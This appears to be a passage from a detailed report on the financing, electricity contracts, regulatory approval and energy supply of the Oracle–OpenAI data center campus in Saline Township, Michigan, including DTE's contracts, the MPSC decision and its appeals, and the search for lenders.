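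At an average of $60 billion a year, or $15 billion a quarter, the Oracle contract alone would cost one and a half times OpenAI's revenue in that quarter. If payments instead begin at $30 billion a year, they would equal 75% of that revenue. OpenAI also has to pay its staff and other suppliers, including CoreWeave.

The contract is therefore affordable only if OpenAI's revenue keeps growing quickly or investors cover the difference. If revenue tripled again by the third quarter of 2027, to $30 billion, an average payment to Oracle would take half of it, which would still be a heavy burden but one a growing company might manage. However, EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and that the company's quarterly performance was nearly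 20% below its internal projections. Two flat months after a 50% jump do not establish a trend, but they matter more for a company with fixed commitments of this size.

Investors have continued to fund OpenAI, which raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). That would cover a little over two months of its average payments to Oracle. At the same valuation, OpenAI could in principle raise $60 billion by selling new shares equal to about 5% of the company.

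Oracle tried to settle doubts about the contract on November 20 by announcing that it had "secured all the funding we need" to carry it out. Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, noted that the company posted the statement one minute after US markets closed and dismissed in advance any media reports to the contrary, without naming any. The funding included financing from suppliers and a $20 billion sale of debt and shares that month, although in June Oracle had expected to issue no more bonds in 2026.

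The announcement is reassuring about Oracle's ability to finish and equip the data centers, but Oracle's forecasts also depend on whether OpenAI can pay for them afterwards. Oracle expects its operations to bring in more cash than it spends on capital projects from the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027, and aims for a surplus of more than $30 billion the following year. By then OpenAI should be making payments under the $300 billion contract. A stock market listing could provide much of the money, but The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027.

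## October to December 2025: the electricity contract and the fight over its approval

On October 31, 2025, the day after the companies announced that the campus would join Stargate, DTE Electric asked the Michigan Public Service Commission (MPSC) to approve two contracts for powering the campus. DTE withdrew the filing and resubmitted it on November 3, according to the MPSC's *Order* (2026) on a later request in the same case, U-21990.

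The customer in both contracts is Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary. The primary supply agreement covers the electricity, and the second requires Green Chile to pay for large batteries. DTE Electric (2025) told the commission that the campus would begin drawing power in January 2027 and reach its full 1,383 megawatts by December of that year. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represented several opponents, said in its statement *Advocates Disappointed by Michigan PSC Decision to Fast-Track Opaque DTE Deal* that the campus would add more than 10% to DTE's peak demand and perhaps more than 25% to its electricity sales.

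DTE asked for ex parte approval, under which no other party could demand documents or question its witnesses. Michigan law allows this when a change in rates "will not result in an increase in the cost of service" to the utility's customers. DTE argued that its contracts met this condition because Green Chile would pay an existing rate and help cover costs that other customers already bear. The contracts contained deadlines tied to the campus's opening schedule, and DTE wanted an answer by December 5, according to a press release from Attorney General Dana Nessel archived by Political Emails. The MPSC has ten months to decide an ordinary rate case, and a review that long would have ended only about four months before the campus was due to start using power.

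### The contract against the standard tariff

Green Chile will pay D11, DTE's published rate for large customers, plus the usual surcharges. It was already eligible for that rate without a special contract. DTE negotiated extra commitments because the standard terms suit a factory much better than a customer that uses as much electricity as a city.

The Michigan Public Service Commission (2025) had approved similar commitments on November 6, after a contested case, as standing terms for every new customer above a certain size at Consumers Energy, the state's other big electric utility. The largest customer on Consumers' ordinary large-business rate used only 28 megawatts.

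| Term | DTE's standard D11 rate | Green Chile's contract | Consumers Energy's data center terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 years | About 19 years | At least 15 years |
| Minimum billing demand | 65% for power supply, 50% for distribution | 80% | 80% |
| Leaving early | No stated termination payment | Up to ten years of minimum bills | Exit fee and four years' notice |
| Security for payment | None in the rate schedule | Guaranty from a parent company, plus a letter of credit if its credit rating is too low | Cash or a letter of credit, unless the utility justifies a guaranty |

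The supply agreement runs until February 28, 2045, the year the campus's bonds fall due. Green Chile may extend it twice, by ten years each time. It can delay the build-up of its demand by up to 12 months in total, but it cannot reduce the 1,383 megawatts.

The 80% minimum billing demand applies to demand charges, one of the two main parts of a large customer's bill. Demand charges depend on the highest rate at which the customer draws power, and they help pay for plants and wires that DTE must keep ready whether or not anyone uses them. The other part, energy charges, depends on how many kilowatt-hours the customer uses.

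At full capacity, DTE charges the campus for at least 80% of 1,383 megawatts, or about 1,106 megawatts, even if it draws only 500 or the halls stand empty. If it draws more than this minimum, such as 1,300 megawatts, DTE charges it for what it draws. An empty campus would still pay much less than 80% of a full bill, because it would use almost no energy. The commission blurred this distinction between power and energy when it announced that the operator would pay for at least 80% of "the contracted electricity use".

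The new contract probably improves on the standard terms by more than the difference in percentages. The 65% minimum in D11 is a "ratchet", a floor that utilities usually base on the customer's past peak demand. A campus that never opened would have no past demand, so it might owe little for power supply under D11. The new minimum is based on how much power Green Chile reserved, regardless of how much it has used.

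### If Oracle leaves

If Green Chile ends the agreement within ten years of reaching full load, it owes the minimum bill for each month left until the tenth anniversary, or for 24 months if fewer remain. After the tenth anniversary, it owes 24 months of minimum bills. Neal Foley, the DTE manager who testified for the contracts, said DTE designed the formula to collect at least ten years of minimum bills.

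The sums depend on the size of the minimum bill. At the meeting where the commission voted, Commissioner Shaquila Myers said the minimum termination fee under the supply agreement was $2.3 billion, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *Minutes of the Regular Commission Meeting* (2025). She did not say how many months of minimum bills that covers. A period of 24 months is implausible, because the minimum bills would then be $1.15 billion a year, or about 9.5 cents for every kilowatt-hour the campus could possibly use, before any charge for the energy itself. If the fee covers the full ten years, the minimum bill is about $230 million a year, or $19 million a month.

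On that estimate, and if the campus reaches full load on schedule in December 2027, leaving would cost roughly the following:

| Green Chile leaves in | Years at full load | Minimum bills owed | Approximate payment | Time left on the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2032 | 5 | 60 months | $1.15 billion | 12 years |
| December 2035 | 8 | 24 months | $460 million | 9 years |
| December 2042 | 15 | 24 months | $460 million | 2 years |

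OpenAI's computing contract with Oracle reportedly ends around the first date. If OpenAI did not renew and Oracle found no other use for the campus, Oracle would still owe rent to the project company. It could end the supply agreement by paying DTE more than $1 billion, or keep the agreement and pay the minimum bills as they came due. The total paid to DTE through 2037 would be about the same, so Oracle would have little reason to leave early unless it had given up on the site.

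Leaving in year 15 would be easier on DTE, because Green Chile would pay for all but about two of the months left on the contract. The gap between the payment and the remaining term is widest around year eight, when the payment has fallen to two years of minimum bills and the contract has nine years left. The 19-year term is therefore better understood as a firm commitment of ten years, after which Oracle can leave by paying for two more.

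These dollar figures are estimates partly because D11 will change. DTE can ask for higher rates, and the minimum bill would rise with them. Outsiders can start from the published rate, but DTE blacked out much of the contracts. In the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel on the MPSC Approving DTE’s Application* (2025), Nessel complained that nobody outside the commission and the companies knew what exit fee would apply before December 2027. Foley's formula seems to cover that period, but it doesn't specify whether Green Chile would owe bills based on the full 1,383 megawatts or on the smaller amount it had reserved by then.

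### Who pays if Green Chile cannot

Green Chile is a subsidiary that might be unable to make a termination payment, so DTE required a guaranty from a parent company, which promises to pay if Green Chile does not. If the parent's credit rating is too low, Green Chile must also supply a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay. The commissioners know the amount of the collateral and the conditions that would trigger a letter of credit, but the public does not.

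Commissioner Katherine Peretick said the collateral far exceeded the 50% standard in the Consumers Energy decision. The opponents object to its form. In that decision, six weeks earlier, the commission had declined to accept a parent company's guaranty as the default form of security, partly because an industry-wide slump could hurt the parent at the same time as the customer. It could still accept one if the utility showed that the parent was a sound risk. The Michigan Environmental Council, NRDC and Sierra Club's *Brief of Appellants* (2026) argues that DTE never showed this about Oracle, although both Moody's and S&P had put the company's credit rating on a negative outlook, and that the contract also allows an unnamed Oracle affiliate to give the guaranty.

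This criticism is fair, because Oracle's guaranty is weakest in the situation the commission was worried about. The guaranty also means that DTE and the campus's bondholders rely on the same company, and both would be trying to collect from Oracle if it could not pay its bills. A letter of credit would put DTE in a better position than the bondholders, but Oracle would have to arrange one just as banks were becoming less willing to lend to it.

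To further protect DTE's other customers, the commission approved the contracts on the condition that Green Chile's payments "will at least cover the costs to serve the Customer". It also warned DTE that it could not pass any shortfall in the collateral on to those customers. For example, if Green Chile defaulted while owing $1.15 billion and DTE recovered only $700 million from Oracle and its banks, DTE's shareholders would have to absorb the remaining $450 million. Peretick said that if DTE found that risk unacceptable, it could apply again through a contested case.

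DTE accepted the conditions in its own words on January 15, 2026, in a letter stating that "the aggregate revenues generated by the customer will cover the costs to serve ...". Nessel thought the word "aggregate" changed the meaning. Suppose the campus cost $100 million to serve in its first year but paid only $60 million, then paid $40 million more than its costs two years later. Its aggregate payments would cover its costs, but other customers could have covered the $40 million shortfall in the meantime. *AG Files Motion To Reopen "Conditional Approval" Of DTE Data Center Contracts* (Mathews, 2026) reported that Nessel asked the commission to reopen the case over the wording.

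Enforcing the promise is a bigger difficulty than its wording. DTE runs one grid for all its customers, so someone has to decide how much of the need for a new power line or plant comes from the campus. The environmental groups point out in their brief that the commission set no procedure for comparing the campus's costs with its payments. The warning about collateral also appears in the order's discussion section, not in its list of requirements. Myers had addressed some of this at the December meeting, saying that future rate cases would assign the costs and that the commission could order DTE to explain itself at any time if costs fell on other customers. The promise's value therefore depends on the commission's willingness to enforce it over two decades, under members whom governors have yet to appoint.

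### The $300 million benefit

Peretick told the meeting that the contracts would give DTE's other customers a net benefit of "up to $300m per year". Michigan Public's *Michigan regulators approve Saline Twp data center request with conditions* quotes her as saying "approximately $300 million per year". The Michigan Public Service Commission's announcement, *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center with conditions* (2025), attributes a figure of about $300 million to DTE's calculations but doesn't state a period.

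DTE forecast that the benefit would be near zero in 2026, reach almost $300 million in 2029, and start to decline in 2030. This is less than rounder versions of the forecast suggest, because the $300 million figure is for the best year rather than a typical one.

If the campus helps pay DTE's fixed costs, and pays separately for the batteries DTE needs to serve it, other customers' share of the fixed costs can fall. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. Those customers would benefit when the commission next set rates, because their rates would rise less than otherwise.

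But DTE has to spend money first. It expects to build a $300 million substation for the campus. The site's owner is advancing $40 million, probably the same sum that the developer's lawyer called a nonrefundable deposit in court, and DTE plans to recover the other $260 million through the rates that all its customers pay. Another $200 million for transmission upgrades would go into a surcharge on every customer's bill. The project's critics were referring to these expenses when they cited nearly $500 million in upfront costs, a figure reported by Davidson (2026). The expenses also qualify OpenAI's promise that the project would pay for upgrades to the electricity supply. DTE says the campus will pay for them over time through its bills, and that the payments will exceed the cost.

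In the first year, the substation would add about $35 million to what DTE needs to collect from customers, and the transmission work would add about $30 million. Minimum bills of $230 million a year would cover both more than three times over, and a five-year exit payment of $1.15 billion would be more than double the total connection cost. It is unclear whether the payments would also cover fuel and any new power plants, which could cost far more. For the best year in its forecast, DTE must be assuming that the campus runs at or near full load, because the $300 million net benefit is more than the minimum bills would bring in.

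The forecast also depends on how much renewable power DTE must add to meet state targets as its sales grow. Foley disclosed that the model included about 1.8 gigawatts of new solar. Another DTE witness estimated that meeting the whole requirement with solar would take 3.2 gigawatts. DTE may have planned to make up the difference with other sources, but it did not publish the costs it used.

Outsiders cannot check the rest of the calculation. DTE did not file the model, and the commission's staff read it on a website DTE controlled, where they could not download or edit anything. According to the environmental groups, analysts normally get the working spreadsheet so they can follow the formulas and change the assumptions. The commission's chair, Dan Scripps, said its staff can test assumptions and reproduce modeling results. The order concluded that the model showed a benefit, which is a weaker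 finding than independent confirmation that the benefit will occur.

The most useful public evidence is a table DTE attached to a reply, which compares rates with and without the campus. It shows delivery charges rising for every class of customer, by $39.7 million in the first year, and production charges falling by more than that once the campus reaches full load. Most customers pay both charges, but some businesses buy their electricity from other suppliers and pay DTE only for delivery. By DTE's figures, those businesses would pay more for delivery without benefiting from the lower production charges.

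### Seven weeks and no contested case

Nessel asked for a contested case on November 6. Groups representing industrial customers, environmentalists and ratepayers made similar requests, some with sworn statements from experts who found technical problems in DTE's description of its model. A contested case would have let them obtain DTE's documents under confidentiality rules, call their own witnesses and cross-examine Foley.

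The commission instead held an online hearing on December 3. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *Notice of Public Hearing* called it "legislative in nature", meaning that people could comment but not take part as they would in a trial. Planet Detroit reported that more than 5,500 comments had arrived by the morning of the vote, and that many asked for a contested case or opposed the campus. Over 20 state lawmakers also called for a full hearing, according to Earthjustice's *Groups Ask Court to Overturn Rushed Approval of DTE’s Oracle Data Center*. Union and business representatives supported the project. Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who had appointed all three commissioners, also supported it and wrote to them in favor of the contracts.

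On December 18, the commission approved them 3–0. Members of the audience interrupted several times, and another 865 people followed the meeting remotely.

Scripps defended the process at length, saying the commission often approves contracts this way. He cited recent ones between DTE and Ford, Fiat Chrysler and the University of Michigan, which together covered more than 1,150 megawatts, close to the campus's demand. But those contracts are not closely comparable, because in them customers paid DTE to procure solar power toward their own renewable energy goals. None seems to have involved connecting a huge new user to the grid, which creates most of the risk to other customers.

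Scripps's second argument was that commission staff had read both contracts without redactions and audited DTE's application. He was right to reject the claim, which opponents sometimes made, that nobody had reviewed the contracts. The contracts also compare well with DTE's standard terms.

But the staff checked DTE's claims without hearing from anyone who had a reason to challenge them. The Environmental Law & Policy Center's *Michigan Regulators Conditionally Approve DTE’s Saline Township Data Center Power Plan* criticized the decision for substituting the staff's evaluation for "meaningful public review". Charlotte Jameson of the Michigan Environmental Council objected that the commission had ordered DTE to analyze the campus's effects in several later cases, when it could have opened a contested case and obtained the answers before approving anything.

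### Rehearing and appeal

Nessel petitioned for a rehearing on January 8, 2026, and filed a motion to reopen the case on February 5. The commission unanimously denied both on March 27, without discussion at its meeting, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General's Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026). In its written order, the commission held that she and the other petitioners had no standing to seek a rehearing because they were not parties to the case. They were not parties because the commission had decided the case ex parte, over their objections.

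Nessel appealed the approval to the Michigan Court of Appeals on April 17, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Appeal of MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center* (2026). The environmental groups and the Great Lakes Renewable Energy Association filed their own appeals.

Much of the case depends on the meaning of "will not result in an increase". In 1997, the same court upheld ex parte approval of a discount Consumers Energy had given one large customer. Frank Kelley, then the attorney general, argued that other customers might later have to make up the lost revenue. The court answered that approving the discount did not by itself raise anyone's rates, and that the utility would have to ask for an increase in a later case, with a full hearing. The MPSC reads that decision as allowing ex parte approval even if a contract "could—or even likely will" lead a utility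 to ask for more money.

The environmental groups reply that the earlier increase was speculative, while DTE has already said it will charge all its customers for the substation. They also argue that the 1997 court deferred to the commission's reading of the law, a practice the Michigan Supreme Court rejected in 2008. Scripps had argued in December that the commission met the stricter standard Kelley unsuccessfully proposed, because it required DTE to absorb any unrecovered cost.

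Michigan appeals panels normally have to follow their own court's published decisions, so the 1997 ruling favors the commission. The opponents may do better with their complaint about evidence, which does not require the court to abandon that ruling. Judges review an agency's decision on the documents in its file, and this file contains neither the full contracts nor the model behind the claimed benefit, so a court has little with which to test the commission's central finding. The commission's position is also weak on customers who pay only for delivery. They could pay more even if the campus covered its costs in total, which is what the condition on DTE concerns.

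Nessel and the environmental groups filed their main briefs on August 6, 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled, so the commission's March 27 denial is the latest decision.

The environmental groups want the court to cancel the approval and send the contracts back for a contested case. The financing closed 13 days after Nessel appealed, so investors bought the campus's bonds while this risk was outstanding. If the commission lost, the campus could still get power, because DTE says it must serve any customer in its territory and Green Chile qualifies for D11. But a loss could remove the long term, the 80% minimum and the termination payment until the commission approved them again. In the short run, that might be worse for DTE's other customers than the present contract.

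### Terms for the next data center

The commission also ordered DTE to propose a standing tariff for very large customers within 90 days (by mid-March 2026). DTE must support it with six cost-of-service studies, which compare different ways of dividing the utility's costs among its customers. The tariff will go through a contested case this time, and its terms are supposed to follow those the commission set for Consumers Energy.

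The tariff will matter a good deal for later projects. In late 2025 DTE was in advanced talks over about 3 gigawatts of additional data center demand, more than twice the demand of the Saline Township campus. It also saw opportunities for another 3 to 4 gigawatts.

It will not apply to Green Chile, whose contract stays in force. But the supply agreement lets Green Chile move to a newer rate if the commission finds that other customers do not subsidize it. Green Chile cannot ask until two years after it reaches full load and must then give two years' notice, so the earliest it could switch is around the end of 2031.

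## 2026 onward: where the electricity will come from

In October 2025, DTE's chief executive, Joi Harris, told investors that the Saline Township campus would not require additional fossil fuel generation. But Planet Detroit reported that each further gigawatt of data centers might require a new gas plant. According to Construction Owners, Harris later said that "existing capacity and planned energy storage" would support the growth in demand. In September 2026, DTE asked regulators to let it build two gas plants.

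### Capacity and energy

Capacity, measured in megawatts, is the most power a plant can deliver at one moment. Energy, measured in megawatt-hours, is what it delivers over time. A utility needs enough capacity for the busiest hour of the year, often on a hot summer afternoon, and enough energy for all 8,760 hours.

If the campus drew its full 1,383 megawatts all year, it would use about 12.1 million megawatt-hours. Actual use will probably be somewhat lower, because computers rarely all run at full power at the same time.

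*Michigan’s Data Center Boom Demands a Clean Energy Strategy—Not Delay* (Shaver, 2025), a post for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, estimated that the campus would raise DTE's load by roughly 25%. If that refers to energy and the campus runs at full power, that implies DTE now sells about 48 million megawatt-hours a year. The increase in peak demand is much smaller, a little over 10% by Earthjustice's estimate, because homes and offices use far more power on a hot afternoon than at 3 a.m., while a data center uses about the same amount at both times. Batteries help only with the peak, not with the proportionally larger increase in the energy DTE has to supply.

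### The storage agreement

The second of Green Chile's two contracts with DTE is for batteries. DTE will develop up to 1,383 megawatts of them, to match the campus's maximum demand, and Green Chile will pay the full cost of each project over 15 years. DTE will run the batteries as part of its wider grid, charging them when wholesale power is cheap and selling the stored power when prices rise in the market run by MISO, the regional grid operator. DTE Electric will credit the earnings to Green Chile, minus the cost of charging.

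On March 27, 2026, the Michigan Public Service Commission approved the first three battery projects for the campus, totaling 332 megawatts: Cold Creek in Branch County, Fish Creek in Montcalm County and Pine River in Gratiot County. DTE had found them through a competitive tender for its own storage needs (Michigan Public Service Commission, 2026). It took the highest-scoring bids for its other customers and chose the campus's batteries from the rest. DTE still had to apply for approval of the other 1,051 megawatts, some of which outside companies will own.

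The three projects cost an average of $14.40 a month per kilowatt, or about $57 million a year. At the same price, the full 1,383 megawatts would cost Green Chile about $239 million a year, before any market earnings, and $3.6 billion over 15 years. That would roughly double its fixed payments to DTE, if the earlier estimate of $230 million a year in minimum bills is right. Commissioner Shaquila Myers put the minimum fee for leaving the storage agreement at $3.9 billion, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission (2025). The fee is close to the $3.6 billion estimate, which suggests that DTE set it to recover about the full cost of the batteries.

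Later projects could cost more. DTE expects federal tax credits of 40% for Fish Creek and 50% for the other two, and it took steps in 2025 to protect those credits from a rule change. The commission left open how future rate cases will divide the batteries' costs. Green Chile has promised to pay all of those costs, but the commission will review the actual spending only after the batteries are running.

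Shaver criticized DTE for putting batteries wherever they were cheapest to connect. Batteries near the campus might have reduced the need for new substations and transmission lines, but none of the first three sites is in a county that borders Washtenaw. Cheap connections mainly benefit Green Chile, which pays for the batteries. DTE plans to recover most of the cost of connecting the campus from all its customers, so the battery sites that are cheapest for Oracle may cost other customers more.

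The schedule is also tight. The campus's demand is due to build up during 2027, and DTE expects the first three batteries to be running by the end of June. If demand rose evenly, the campus would by then be drawing about 700 megawatts, more than twice what those batteries can deliver, and DTE would need its other resources to cover the rest of the summer peak. DTE told investors in April 2026 that construction was under way, according to the transcript of its parent company DTE Energy's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). CBS News reported that DTE still expected the campus to come online by the end of 2027. It is unclear how much of the substation and transmission work DTE has finished.

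### What batteries can do

A hypothetical utility has plants that can produce 10,000 megawatts. Its customers use 9,500 megawatts on the busiest evening and 6,000 in the middle of the night. A data center that always draws 1,400 megawatts raises evening demand to 10,900, so the utility is 900 megawatts short. At night, demand is only 7,400 megawatts, so the plants have 2,600 megawatts to spare for charging batteries, which can cover the evening gap.

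The utility has avoided building a plant, but its existing plants, or other plants it buys power from, now have to produce an average of 1,400 megawatts more over the year. They also have to replace the energy that batteries lose in charging and discharging, typically 10% to 20% of what goes in.

Large batteries commonly run for about four hours at full power. At that duration, 1,383 megawatts of batteries would deliver about 5,500 megawatt-hours on a full charge, a sixth of what the campus could use in a day. This is enough for a short evening peak, but in a cold spell lasting several days, with some power plants out of service, the batteries might run down and have little chance to recharge.

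For this reason, a megawatt of batteries does not always count as a megawatt of reliable capacity. MISO is moving to a method that credits each resource for what it can deliver when the grid is most likely to run short. The commission ordered DTE to use that method to recalculate the campus's effect on the utility's capacity needs. The result will be a better test of whether the batteries cover the campus than the matching 1,383-megawatt figures are.

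The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC goes big on batteries* (2026) notes that the campus's batteries will have more capacity than DTE's Blue Water Energy Center, a 1,150-megawatt gas plant. The comparison is correct for capacity but misleading about energy, because Blue Water could in principle generate 10 million megawatt-hours a year, while the batteries will take more energy to charge than they deliver.

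### Which plants would run more

Shaver objected mainly that DTE had explained in its filing how batteries would cover peak demand but not where the energy would come from. DTE had put off addressing its long-term energy needs until the resource plan it would file in 2026.

The application makes Green Chile contribute to the "incremental fuel and purchased power costs" of serving the campus, so DTE evidently expects to burn more fuel, buy more power, or both. Nuclear reactors, wind farms and solar panels generally already produce as much as they can. Until DTE builds more of them, most of the campus's energy will probably come from coal and gas plants running for more hours, including plants elsewhere in the MISO market.

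Harris's statement about fossil fuel generation is therefore more convincing about construction than about emissions. DTE may well have had spare capacity. Planet Detroit reported that Harris said on the October 2025 call that data center growth would help customers as DTE sold excess generation. But running existing gas and coal plants more still adds pollution. A modern gas plant emits about 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a coal plant about 1 ton, so supplying the campus entirely from gas would add roughly 5 million tons a year, and entirely from coal roughly 12 million. Bryan Smigielski of the Sierra Club in Michigan complained that DTE's filing did not account for these emissions.

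Oracle has described its contribution as "emissions-free battery storage", according to WJR (2026). Although the batteries themselves emit nothing, the power plants that charge them may produce emissions.

The extra fuel could also affect other customers' bills. DTE recovers its fuel and purchased-power costs through a surcharge that averages them over the electricity it sells. If its existing 48 million megawatt-hours cost $30 each and the campus's 12 million cost $40 each, the average would rise to $32, and the other customers together would pay $96 million more a year. If the campus's energy cost less than the existing average, they would save money. DTE has promised that the campus will cover its costs, which should include any such increase.

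### If the grid runs short

When power plants cannot meet demand, a grid operator may order utilities to disconnect customers to prevent a wider collapse. The commission approved the contracts on condition that DTE change its emergency procedures so that the campus loses power, in whole or in part, before any other DTE customer. Scripps, the commission's chair, said DTE could disconnect the campus directly or arrange for it to reduce its own use.

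This is a valuable protection for other customers. The batteries are connected to DTE's wider grid, so after DTE cut off the campus, they could keep supplying homes and businesses until they ran down. In those hours, other customers could be better off than they would have been without the campus.

DTE will probably use the rule rarely, if ever. The Michigan Public Service Commission noted that Michigan had not had a forced shutoff for lack of generation since MISO began running its energy market. The rule does not prevent the more familiar outages, caused by storms bringing down local lines, or protect customers from high power prices. It would matter more if demand from data centers across the region grew faster than the power supply.

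### Michigan's renewable and clean energy targets

A 2023 law, Public Act 235, requires Michigan's electricity providers to reach 50% renewable energy by 2030 and 60% by 2035, as Earthjustice's *Michigan’s Public Service Commission Grapples with AI Data Center Load* explains. The law also sets a broader clean energy standard of 80% by 2035 and 100% by 2040. Nuclear power counts toward that standard, as do gas plants that capture at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

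Because the targets are percentages of sales, a new customer raises the amount of renewable energy that DTE needs. At full power, the campus would add about 6 million megawatt-hours a year under the 2030 target and about 7.3 million under the 2035 target. Producing the larger amount would take about 3.3 gigawatts of solar panels, assuming they average a quarter of their rated output. That is close to the 3.2 gigawatts in DTE's testimony and more than twice the campus's capacity, though the panels would supply only part of its electricity.

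DTE expected to have enough renewable energy to meet the targets until 2033, but Shaver doubted that this left enough time. At the end of 2025, Shaver expected DTE to update its renewable plan in December 2026 and win approval about a year later. DTE would then have less than five years, and new solar and wind projects wait three to four years for a connection to the grid. The commission's order called for an amended plan alongside DTE's next resource plan, which DTE filed in September 2026, so the review could end a few months earlier. Even then, DTE would have little room for delays. News From The States reported that Charlotte Jameson of the Michigan Environmental Council has asked whether DTE will eventually seek an extension of the clean energy deadlines.

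DTE Energy says in a December 2025 leaflet, *Protecting Customers, Powering the Future*, that the state will still meet its goals because new data centers mean more renewables and batteries, "financed by the data centers". This description fits the batteries better than the renewables, because Green Chile pays for the batteries directly but contributes to renewable projects through the same surcharge as other customers. DTE's later contract with Google, for a one-gigawatt data center in Van Buren Township, pairs storage with renewable energy and demand response, in which a customer uses less power when supplies are tight.

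### With the campus and without it

The commission ordered DTE to show in several later filings what difference the campus makes:

| Filing | What DTE must show |
|---|---|
| Resource plan and clean energy plan | Resources needed to serve its customers with and without the campus |
| Amended renewable energy plan | Resources needed to meet the renewable targets with and without the campus, and fair ways to recover the extra cost |
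| Capacity demonstration | The campus's effect on capacity needs under MISO's new method |
| Energy waste reduction plan | The extra cost of meeting the state's efficiency target, and surcharges that protect other customers |

In its renewable plan, DTE must consider alternatives to charging the same amount per meter. Under that kind of charge, the campus might pay little more toward new wind and solar farms than a few houses would. The efficiency target is also based on sales. DTE must achieve annual savings equal to 2% of sales, and the campus would raise the required savings by about 240,000 megawatt-hours. Green Chile has said it intends to help find those savings. If it cannot, DTE would have to find more among its other customers.

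These comparisons are the best available way to separate the campus's costs from everyone else's, but the results will depend on what other demand DTE includes. Removing the Oracle campus might eliminate the need for an expensive plant if both versions include Google's data center, but if neither does, the plant might not be needed even with the Oracle campus. In a separate order, the commission told the state's investor-owned utilities to model high, medium and low growth in data centers, which should help show how much DTE's plans depend on data centers that may never be built.

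### Two gas plants and the end of coal

DTE filed its 20-year resource plan on September 24, 2026. The plan would raise DTE's capacity from 16 gigawatts to 33 gigawatts by 2046 (Allnutt, 2026, *How data centers factor into DTE’s 20-year power plan*). The amount of electricity produced would probably grow by a smaller percentage, since solar panels and wind turbines produce well below their maximum most of the time.

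The plan includes a 1,400-megawatt gas plant in Handy Township, Livingston County, for $3.9 billion and a 700-megawatt plant in Milan Township, Monroe County, for $2.5 billion. Marcellus Drilling News' *DTE Names Sites, Costs for 2 Gas Plants* (2026) reports that DTE would open the first by the end of 2031 and the second by the end of 2032. DTE would close its 3,066-megawatt coal plant at Monroe in two stages, in 2028 and 2032.

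Environmental groups argue that DTE needs the gas plants mainly to meet 2.4 gigawatts of data center demand, the combined size of the Oracle and Google projects. DTE says it needs them mainly to replace Monroe. But in April 2026, DTE spokesperson Ryan Lowry had said the company was considering new round-the-clock plants both to replace Monroe and to serve data centers, according to Planet Detroit (2026).

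Both reasons are probably correct. DTE is losing about 3 gigawatts of supply and gaining 2.4 gigawatts of demand, and either change increases the need for new plants. DTE's earlier forecast gives its position some support. In October 2025, according to Utility Dive, DTE already expected to add 1.5 gigawatts of gas by 2032 and was seeking bids for a gas plant to replace Monroe. But DTE had negotiated the Oracle contracts by then, so the forecast doesn't show what it would have built without the campus. DTE raised the figure to 2.1 gigawatts after signing the Google contract, which is consistent with Harris's warning about further data centers.

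The most difficult period may come before either gas plant opens. The first stage of the Monroe closure is due in 2028, shortly after the campus should reach full load, and the first gas plant would not open until the end of 2031. DTE is adding renewables and will have new batteries, including 1,000 megawatts that the commission approved in March for the utility's other customers. DTE says existing plants and batteries are enough, but a winter shortage in those years would test that claim.

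The reason for building the gas plants also matters legally. According to DTE's leaflet, state law requires any new generation for data centers to come from clean sources. If that is right, a conventional gas plant would be easier to justify as a replacement for Monroe than as a supply for Oracle or Google. DTE Energy's summary of the resource plan, *Building the Energy Grid of the Future*, lists gas without mentioning carbon capture. Without carbon capture, the plants would have less than a decade before the 100% clean energy standard takes effect.

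Customers can take 30 years to pay off a gas plant, according to Earthjustice. If the Handy Township plant opens at the end of 2031, they could be paying for it until about 2061. Green Chile's commitment ends in 2045, and it can leave sooner if it pays to do so. If it left and no comparable customer arrived, DTE's other customers might have to pay a larger share of the plant's cost for more than 15 years, especially if the commission had approved the plant as a replacement for Monroe.

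## Winter 2025–26: the search for lenders

Related Digital had a site, a tenant and an agreement for electricity well before it had the money to build. Blackstone was discussing an investment by September 2025, but Related Digital did not have all the money until late April 2026. During those seven months, lenders who had competed for debt tied to Oracle began asking for higher interest and stronger protection, and some stopped lending.

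### Blackstone pauses and Blue Owl withdraws

Bisnow reported that Blackstone paused its talks when Saline Township refused the rezoning and resumed them after the township agreed to settle. The pause probably lasted little more than a month, from September to mid-October. Blackstone had good reason to wait, because nothing could be built on the project's 575 acres of farmland without permission.

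Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that had been the main backer of Oracle's largest US data centers, also considered backing the campus. In earlier deals it had invested its own money, borrowed billions more, and owned the buildings that Oracle leased. On December 17 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl would not back the Michigan project, which the newspaper valued at $10 billion (Singh, 2025, *Oracle's $10 billion Michigan data center in limbo*).

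According to a summary on the blog awesomecapital (2025), the newspaper's sources said lenders had pushed for stricter lease and debt terms, making the deal less profitable for Blue Owl than its earlier ones. A source quoted in Business Recorder's *Oracle data center plan hit as Blue Owl walks* (2025) put more weight on the lease, saying Blue Owl considered it less favorable than the leases it had helped structure for Oracle elsewhere.

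Even slightly stricter loan terms can substantially reduce an owner's return. If the interest rate on $14 billion of debt rises by one percentage point, annual interest increases by $140 million. Unless the rent also rises, the owners bear the full increase, which equals 7% of a $2 billion investment each year.

Oracle's shares closed down 5.4% that day, according to TechCentral.ie's *Oracle shares fall after key investor pulls out* (2025). They had been falling since mid-September. Oracle's bonds also slipped, and the cost of insuring its debt rose toward levels last seen in the financial crisis, BondbloX reported. Oracle was worth more than $400 billion, so that day's fall erased over $20 billion, more than the whole campus will cost. Shareholders were presumably also worried about Oracle's other leased sites, since few outside investors knew its leases as well as Blue Owl did.

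Oracle replied that Related Digital had chosen "the best equity partner from a competitive group of options", and that this was not Blue Owl. Related Digital's spokesperson, Natalie Ravitz, called reports that Blue Owl had walked away "unequivocally false", according to Carmody (2025) in *Developers dispute that financing for Michigan data center project is "in limbo"*. Neither company named the partner.

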